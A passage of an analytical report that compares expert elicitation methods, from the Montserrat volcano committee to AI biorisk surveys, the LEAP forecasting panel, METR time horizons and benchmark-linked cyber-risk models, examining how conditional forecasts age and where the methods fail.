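Most of the saving comes from work that the panel does not repeat. The members already know the volcano and how to express their uncertainty. The questions change little, and the risk model is ready for new probabilities, so nobody has to spend the 6 to 10 months that EPA's timetable sets aside for defining the problem. The format of the report is also fixed.

The observatory matters at least as much as the committee. It measures earthquakes, gas and ground movement continuously, so the evidence is already collected when the experts meet. If the dome becomes unstable between meetings, the observatory can recommend a new hazard level without waiting for the committee. An organization that copied the committee without the observatory would get an expert meeting every six months and have nothing to rely on in between. The full cost of the arrangement therefore includes the observatory's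 running costs, which the $42,000 leaves out.

### Habit, anchoring and dependence on a few people

The committee has kept the same method for calculating risk since 1997. Aspinall and Wadge explain that a major change could alter the estimates even if the volcano had not changed, which would confuse the public and make officials doubt the results. The same caution can also leave errors in the method uncorrected. The committee could run the old and new methods side by side for a few meetings to show how much of any change in the estimates comes from the method.

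Repeating the same questions can also cause anchoring. An expert who remembers answering 30% six months ago may move to 25% or 35% when the new evidence supports 10%. Nobody seems to have measured this on Montserrat. The organizers could test it cheaply by giving the same evidence to a few volcanologists who haven't seen the earlier answers. *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* reports a separate elicitation on Montserrat in which experts largely agreed about the volcano's current behavior but were much less clear about how it fitted the long-term pattern of similar volcanoes. It also identifies potential biases in their judgments. Regular meetings about the latest data may do little to correct these biases.

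Finally, the panel depends on a small group of people. Aspinall helped to propose the procedure, adapted it for Montserrat and coauthored the evaluation of its forecasts. The procedure needs a specialist facilitator, who Aspinall thinks is not easy to find in a crisis. In 2022, one of the panel's seven members was the director of the observatory that supplies its data. Having the director on the panel helps communication, but outsiders could better judge whether the panel has missed something.

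The committee has kept meeting through a long quiet period. After its November 2024 meeting, it reported continued low-level unrest, according to Discover Montserrat's *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat’s Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest* (2025). Keeping a panel together when little is happening costs money, but it avoids the need to recruit and train a new one when lava starts erupting again.

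### Calibration questions for AI outcomes that have never occurred

Organizers of an AI panel could find plenty of calibration questions, such as what a new model will score on a benchmark next month or what an unpublished trial found about how much a model helped novices. They could then compare the experts' ranges with the actual results to see whose ranges are too narrow.

They would show much less about who can estimate the chance of, say, an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect that skill at one type of task carries over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the relationships between quantities. The Montserrat panel could draw on eruptions of similar volcanoes elsewhere, but there may be no comparable cases for a new kind of AI disaster.

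A panel on the virus XMRV shows how calibration can fail to help. Some researchers believed they had found the virus in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, and people worried about the blood supply. The organizers tested an international group of experts on 17 calibration questions and dropped two as ambiguous. The weighted estimate was that 1 in 279 American adults carried the virus, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500. Later research traced the findings to laboratory contamination, and *Science* retracted the original paper. The true number of infections was probably zero, which was outside the panel's range. The calibration questions tested how well the experts judged quantities, but the mistake was the premise that the virus infected people at all.

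Waiting for outcomes is also a slow way to compare experts' forecasts of rare events. Suppose one expert gives each of ten independent disasters a 1% chance per year and another gives each 0.1%. A year with no disasters favors the second expert by a factor of only (0.999/0.99)¹⁰, or about 1.09. It would take about 25 such years to favor the second expert by 10 to 1.

Organizers can get more from calibration by breaking the outcome into steps. An attack requires someone to attempt it, obtain usable instructions, carry them out and escape detection, and experiments can provide answers for some of these steps. The experts' scores would then be relevant to those parts of the estimate. For the remaining steps, and for the possibility that the list is wrong, the panel would still rely on judgment that nobody has been able to test.

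## The 2025 expert study of AI and biological risk

On July 1, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released what it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons. The study was published about seven months after the first answers were collected. By then, a model had already passed a test that most participants did not expect any model to pass until after 2030.

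### The panel and its answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* used a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had a doctorate.

The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what language models could do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some of the other assumptions raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' results were similar. If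 the risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would mean an average of one such epidemic every 330 years or so, and 1.5% would mean one every 67.

The institute pooled the answers by taking the median of each group, which gives every expert the same influence and keeps one extreme answer from dominating. But a fivefold rise in the median doesn't have to mean that a typical expert expects a fivefold rise, as this invented example shows:

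| | Risk without the assumption | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Expert C | 2% | 2% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Two of the three experts think the assumption makes no difference, yet the median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Reporting the median of the experts' individual changes alongside the group medians would be useful.

The panel may also be unrepresentative. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and only 3% completed the survey. The essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that nobody should change their views much because of a survey with such a low response rate. People who spend a day or two on a survey about AI and bioweapons probably worry about the subject more than their colleagues, which could inflate both their baseline estimates and the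 effect they attribute to AI. The superforecasters' similar answers are somewhat reassuring, because the institute chose them for their forecasting record in geopolitics.

The long survey probably discouraged people from taking part, but it was cheap compared with a seismic study. If the superforecasters needed as long as the experts, the 68 participants spent between 340 and 1,020 hours on it. At eight hours a day and the $1,500 a day assumed for the seismic workshops, their time was worth roughly $64,000 to $191,000. This estimate excludes the organizers' work and the testing of the models.

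### From the first answers to publication

TIME reports that during the fieldwork, Seth Donoughe, a coauthor of the study, was testing AI systems on virology troubleshooting without the participants knowing. Donoughe works at SecureBio, a pandemic prevention nonprofit.

| Date | Event | Time since the fieldwork ended |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024–February 2025 | Participants give their answers | – |
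| April 2025 | SecureBio reveals its test results | About two months |
| July 1, 2025 | The institute publishes the study | Four months |
| First quarter of 2026 | Date by which participants were to imagine the test result | 10–13 months |
| 2028 | Year of the risk estimate | Almost three years or more |

The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team of virologists. This finding, made two months after the last participant had answered, showed that the participants' timing was wrong by at least five years. They had been forecasting when AI would outperform the team, not just match it, but later models have gone well past the virologists. The institute thought models had probably also met a second of its 13 conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

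The answers were between four and seven months old when they came out. Since August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have together released about five new flagship models every four months. Part of the delay was useful, however. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, explains that the researchers measured how teams of virologists do on the test because the experts had linked it to such a large rise in risk. Without that measurement, nobody could have said whether the condition had been met. The institute could still have published the 1.5% estimate in April as a short interim note and left the rest of the paper for July.

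### Why the risk estimate outlasted the timing forecast

If E is the epidemic and C is the condition that AI matches the virologists, an expert's overall estimate should satisfy

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

Suppose an expert gave condition C a 5% chance of being met in time, and put the risk of event E at 1.5% if it was met and 0.24% if it wasn't (the 5% and 0.24% are invented). The overall risk is then 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. Once a model has passed the test, P(C) is 1 and the second term disappears, so the new estimate is 1.5%. The expert was badly wrong about P(C), but P(E | C) does not depend on it.

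If the institute had asked only for the overall risk, its readers in July 2025 would have had an estimate of 0.3% from people who believed that this kind of AI was years away. They would have known that the estimate was probably too low, but would have needed another survey to find out by how much. Because the institute also asked what the risk would be if such AI existed, readers only needed someone to run the test.

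This works because the two questions draw on partly different knowledge. A biologist who doesn't know how fast AI is improving can still have a sensible view of how much good troubleshooting advice would help an amateur. But the questions aren't fully separate, because the biologist also has to imagine how people would use such a model, and someone who underestimates the pace of AI may also misjudge its practical value in either direction.

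### What the condition stands for

The participants thought an early pass was unlikely, so assuming one also meant assuming that AI was advancing faster than they had believed. Their 1.5% estimate may therefore include risks from everything else a faster-moving AI industry would produce.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. An expert thinks there is a 5.6% chance that AI progress is fast. The expert puts the yearly risk at 2% if it is fast and 0.2% if it is not, which gives an overall risk of 0.3%. After hearing that a model has matched the virologists, the expert becomes 72% sure that progress is fast and raises the estimate to 0.72 × 2% + 0.28 × 0.2%, or 1.5%. The test result raises the estimate fivefold even if the tested skill is of no use to an attacker.

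If a developer trained a model to do badly on this one test, the other dangers of fast progress would remain. A model trained specifically on such questions might also pass without the broader abilities that the experts had in mind. The increases from different conditions can't simply be added up. If the second condition that models have probably met also raised the risk by 1.2 percentage points, adding both increases to the baseline would give 2.7%. But the second should add much less if both conditions are signs of the same progress.

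The institute could have separated these effects by also asking about a model that passes the test but is otherwise no better than the models of early 2025. But that question would have been artificial and would have lengthened a survey that most invited experts had already declined.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* makes clear that its risk estimates assumed a test in the first quarter of 2026. A participant who thought even this was early would naturally have imagined a model that had only just reached the virologists' level. Models reached that level almost a year sooner and kept improving. On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, which came out after the study, and that gap is as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Today's models still meet the study's condition,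 but it no longer describes them well, and the study has no estimate for a model far above the threshold.

### The estimated effect of safeguards

For the questions about safeguards, participants assumed instead that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. A milder scenario assumed a tenth. In the first scenario, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if developers kept the most capable models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's refusals), and if major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

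Together, these measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the scenario adds, or about nine tenths. The paper's abstract gives 1.5% and then 0.4%, but the difference between them does not measure the safeguards' effect, because the 1.5% is the estimate for the virology test. The published medians are not enough to work out exactly how far the safeguards would reduce the risk from a model that passes the test.

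The 0.4% is also conditional on both safeguards, which depend on laws as well as on developers. When the study came out, TIME noted that the law did not require the companies to screen the genetic sequences customers ordered. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, listed the first serious bipartisan legislation to mandate screening among the developments of spring 2026. That legislation was still only a bill, so the 0.4% did not yet apply.

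### How a later panel answered

A conditional answer is a prediction of what an expert will believe if the condition comes true and nothing else relevant changes. Researchers can check it by asking the same experts again after the condition comes true. According to TIME, the institute planned to do this and said it would take months, but it does not appear to have published the results by late 2026.

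The closest substitute is a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The nonprofit Active Site approached the institute about the survey in August 2025, so the participants answered well after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline, though it should have been near 1.5% if that panel's 1.5% were a good guide. The estimate was this low even though the later survey used a broader definition, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people.

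The comparison is imperfect because the panels differed and opinions in the second varied enormously. A quarter of its members gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Some may not have known about the test result, or may have thought it revealed little about practical work. Others may have been counting on safeguards. Any of these could explain the gap between the panels, but the gap still weakens the claim in TIME's headline that experts thought AI could already have made pandemics five times more likely. The first panel had said what it would think if AI achieved such a result, and a similar panel surveyed after that had happened did not agree.

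The survey accompanied a randomized trial of whether language models help novices in the laboratory. Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks to complete basic tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. The success rates were 6.6% without the models and 5.2% with them, a difference of about one person if the groups were equal in size. The median forecasts had been 12% without the models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 8% and 16%, although these groups of forecasters were small.

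Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. So experts respond, though modestly, to evidence on how useful AI is in practice. The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so its result is also becoming outdated.

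The participants also estimated the risk given hypothetical results of a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The last is very close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts can make a virus, though the tasks were different, so this could be a coincidence. Still, the panels seem to agree more about conditions that describe what people can do with AI than about the risk implied by a written test score. That is a reason to prefer such conditions, but a trial takes months, and a written test is much quicker to run on a new model.

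Asking the 68 original participants to spend an hour each on a few of the old questions would be fairly cheap, since their time would be worth about $13,000 at the rate used above. The organizers should also ask what else had changed the participants' minds. An expert who moves from 1.5% to 0.4% contradicts the earlier estimate if the reason is that the test turned out to mean little, but not if the reason is new safeguards.

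### Conditions that move with the models

A single threshold produces only two risk estimates, one for models that score below it and one for models that score above it, so it is of little further use once every leading model has passed. Organizers can instead ask experts to estimate the risk at several scores, as with the hypothetical trial results and in some models of AI cyber risk.

They can also let the condition move. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a system in which four leading AI models forecast risks that include human-caused epidemics. The models first predict the best score on Epoch's index six months ahead, and then estimate the risks if the actual score is higher or lower than that. In September 2026 their median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own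 forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. (A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so the figure isn't comparable with the epidemic estimates.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that runs every week, so its conditions can't fall years behind new models. But a general index is only loosely connected to biology, and the answers come from AI models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters as good as the best humans on ordinary questions but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to check because they can only be scored if the condition comes true.

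The Forecasting Research Institute has moved towards broader conditions in its forecasts from human experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimate many of the risks under whole scenarios of AI progress. These scenarios probably go out of date more slowly than a single test result, but people may find it harder to agree on whether one has come true.

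## The monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a rolling elicitation, meaning it surveys largely the same people repeatedly at short intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting answers in June 2025, launched the panel publicly on November 10 that year and plans to continue it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a schedule of about one survey, or wave, a month, with five or six forecasting questions in each. The panelists answer alone and online and, unlike the committee on Montserrat, never meet.

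### Who takes part and what it costs

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

| Group | Pay per survey | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
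| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The timer stops when someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up, so the surveys take longer than recorded and the real hourly pay is lower. At $227 an hour, an expert would earn about $1,800 for an eight-hour day, slightly more than the $1,500 assumed earlier for the seismic workshops. LEAP is cheap because experts spend less than an hour on it at a time.

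The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Paying them all would cost about $59,000. If every wave were that size, three years of monthly payments would total $2.1 million, about as much as EPA's most expensive single elicitation. These figures exclude staff and prizes. Craig Falls and the foundation Open Philanthropy fund the panel.

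Panelists explain each forecast in writing, and the experts' explanations average 92 words. The institute awards prizes for the best explanations and for accuracy. It scores accuracy with rules such as the Brier score, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe.

### What a time horizon measures

Wave 8, in spring 2026, included a question about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than how long the model works.

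METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a human and h is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two numbers give a b of about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a human eight hours, so a model with a "25-minute horizon" can still do some very long tasks.

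The growth rate of the horizon is more reliable than its exact value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal ratios between horizons also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

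### A forecast that events nearly overtook during the survey

The institute collected the Wave 8 answers between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
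| Year by which a horizon of 8 hours is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast, and it covered 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year, 18 days into the 255-day forecast period. With more than seven months of releases to come, the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours was very likely too low, though one miss proves little because a median forecast should be too low about half the time.

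The experts may have extrapolated an old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours at the end of December, which matches the experts' median. But growth had sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would result in 6.4 hours. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to the Mythos result in May, the 80% horizon doubled about every three months, although METR changed its set of tasks in between.

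Cotra, who works at METR and knows the measure well, made a similar mistake. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at year's end was 24 hours, up from about 5 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the Wave 8 results on June 2, 22 days after the survey closed, compared with four months for its biological risk study. Faster publication would not have helped with the time-horizon question, because METR's result came out while panelists were still answering. The published medians combine answers from before and after May 8, but the institute could compare the two sets to see how quickly panelists react to news.

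The measure has become less precise as models have improved. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn in the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on judgment than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

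Changing the test complicates a panel's forecasts. In April the experts predicted a number from one set of tasks, but by the end of the year METR was using another. METR had also revised the set in January. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 earlier models, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. When models are measured on both sets, the institute can convert old forecasts to the new scale, but only roughly.

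### Monthly surveys, yearly updates

LEAP produces new forecasts every month, but mostly on new subjects. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat some questions once a year and ask the others only once. Wave 10, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports, for example, that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The report contains no new forecast of time horizons.

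If the institute repeated the time-horizon question after a year, the second survey would run in April 2027, after the result for 2026 was known. At their recent pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would together release about 15 flagship models between the two surveys. For any single question, LEAP is therefore slower than the Montserrat committee, which reassessed the same volcano every six months. The institute could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping two or three questions in every wave and rotating the rest.

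Wave 8 did repeat one question from Wave 1, nine months earlier. It uses a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panelists estimated how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040. The institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and of the public:

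| Group | Average expected level, Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

LEAP follows the same individuals over time, so it can show whether they changed their minds. Two separate surveys could have produced the same averages without anyone doing so, because different people answered. In LEAP, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so most of the large changes canceled out. Some of these changes may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Asking a few panelists again after a week would show how much of the change is noise.

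Repeating the survey can also reveal a bias that a single survey could not. People who use evidence well should be as likely to revise a forecast up as down, because they have already allowed for the progress they expect. One upward revision only means that the news was more impressive than expected. Upward revisions year after year would suggest that the panel keeps underestimating AI, and readers could correct for that.

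### What the panel gives up for speed

An expert who answers six questions in 44 minutes spends about seven minutes on each, including the written explanation. Over a year of 12 surveys, that is about nine hours for some 70 questions. Experts in the biological risk study were asked to spend 5 to 15 hours on a single subject, and the Yucca Mountain volcano experts spent at least 25 days on theirs.

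LEAP also has no discussion among panelists. Murphy and colleagues explain that debate generally did not resolve disagreements in the institute's earlier tournament. This is a reasonable argument against using debate to reach a consensus, but discussion can also correct factual mistakes. A panelist who knew that time horizons were doubling every four months could have told the others. The institute is exploring ways to show panelists some of each other's explanations, which would bring LEAP closer to the Delphi method, where people revise anonymous estimates after seeing the group's reasons. But a second round would take time, and some participants would probably drop out.

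The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by 4% between the second and third. The 264 people who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8 are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. This retention is decent for a monthly survey, although the people who stay may be more interested in AI, or less busy, than those who leave. Fatigue can also set in before people drop out, and shorter explanations or more copying of the figures supplied with the questions would be signs of it.

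The panel was self-selected before the first survey, since 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the main sampling lists, or 7%, took part. About 28% of the respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight and found that this hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people with similar backgrounds. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so some questions aren't answered by the panelists who know most about them.

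Quick publication leaves less time for outside review. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the institute's summary of Wave 5. The summary called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because they expected AI to beat a benchmark of human forecasting by 2028. The full report added that many panelists thought the test favored AI, for instance because it includes many questions about weather and financial data. The summary did mention that the significance of the result was disputed, and Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. But Good Judgment is right that most readers see only the summary.

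### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

The first report contained a more serious error. Wave 1 described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

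These are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b if it doesn't. The expected share is then

pa + (1 − p)b.

In this invented example, three experts with very different views all give the same answer:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share if it doesn't | Answer |
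|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Expert B | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only Expert B's answer is also the probability of rapid progress. The experts' probabilities can't be worked out from the 23% without a and b, which the experts were not asked for.

Readers pointed this out within days of the launch. The institute at first defended the wording, arguing that forecasting a group's judgment is an established technique. After more criticism, it revised the report by December 2, 22 days after the release, to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It had also accepted an earlier complaint that the results should make clear that panelists were choosing the closest of three scenarios, none of which had to come true exactly.

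Correcting the report did not fix the data. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one panelist later admitted answering as if it asked for a probability. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions. The institute dropped another of the 18 questions in the first three waves, on AI in schools, because panelists had understood it in opposite ways. An afternoon's trial in which a few experts explained aloud what they were estimating might have caught both problems.

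The institute had a good reason to ask for forecasts of the panel's votes. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. The institute also said that the error did not greatly affect its results. This is partly true, because in their answers to other questions, the experts also expected slower change than the heads of AI companies did. But the 23% was prominent in the summary and was probably the number most readers wanted. The institute could have asked each expert for their own probability first and then for a forecast of the votes.

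Wave 8 used a better version of the question. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The term roughly means AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert's answer was 80%. This is the probability of an event that the institute can check, though the outcome still depends on how the panel votes.

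### How well experts have predicted AI progress

The institute has a longer record from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI then achieved:

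| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes favor the experts over the superforecasters, but one wrong belief about the speed of AI could have caused all four misses. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that would apply if the outcomes were independent. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had in 2024.

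In Wave 4 of LEAP, which closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard coding benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the post, so a few solved problems could account for the apparent five-year error. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

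However, some low forecasts partly reflected a prize's rules, not just doubts about AI. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of the panelists with low forecasts cited the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favors such rules. For benchmark scores a few months ahead, a sponsor could probably extend the recent trend instead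 of using the panel's time.

A panel is more useful for questions with no trend to extend, such as how much harm a new ability might cause. But its record on benchmarks is little evidence of its accuracy on those questions. In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the institute can't settle disagreements about those risks by listening only to the forecasters who did best on the first 38 questions.

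## AI cyber-risk models that link expert estimates to benchmark scores

Surveying experts again after every release is slow, so SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asks them about benchmark scores instead of particular models. When a new model is released, an analyst can run the benchmark on it and look up the experts' estimates for that score. This extends the biological risk study's single conditional questions to a range of scores, so that one study can apply to many AI models, as a regional earthquake model applies to many sites.

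### A two-hour pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that tested linking expert estimates to benchmark scores for a single technical step of a cyberattack on a large company. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that a criminal group had a 25% chance of completing this step without AI. The experts in the pilot estimated how much that chance would rise if the group could use a language model.

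The organizers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, to describe the model's ability. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. The organizers chose five puzzles with first solve times between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve.

SaferAI used a variant of the Delphi method called IDEA, in which experts discuss the question but don't have to agree. The experts had 7.5 minutes to study each puzzle and make an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimate. The organizers invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question in the two-hour online workshop. Those who could accept payment received $200.

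The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide because the workshop's two discussion groups disagreed. One thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that real attacks were much messier than puzzles.

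Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question, which left five estimates for the fourth puzzle. Before the discussion, the three experts in the first group averaged 52% and the two in the second averaged 34%. Afterward, the first group's estimates ranged from 55% to 60% and both estimates in the second were 33%, so discussion widened the gap between the group averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. With so few people, the result depended partly on who was in which group.

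The experts also asked how well the company defended itself and whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once. Some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. More time and a clearer scenario would help with these problems. The disagreement about what puzzles show is harder to resolve. The organizers concluded that resolving it would require more realistic tests, such as trials of how much AI helps people, rather than more puzzles.

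### From one step to a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They worked in six stages:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and keep those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
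2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the steps of an attack and the damage from a successful one.
3. Estimate every factor without AI from past cases and published data, and have a specialist check the values.
4. Choose a benchmark for each factor, either Cybench or BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given level on the benchmark.
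6. Combine the answers by simulation.

If N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year and D the average damage from a success, the expected yearly loss is

N × A × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × D.

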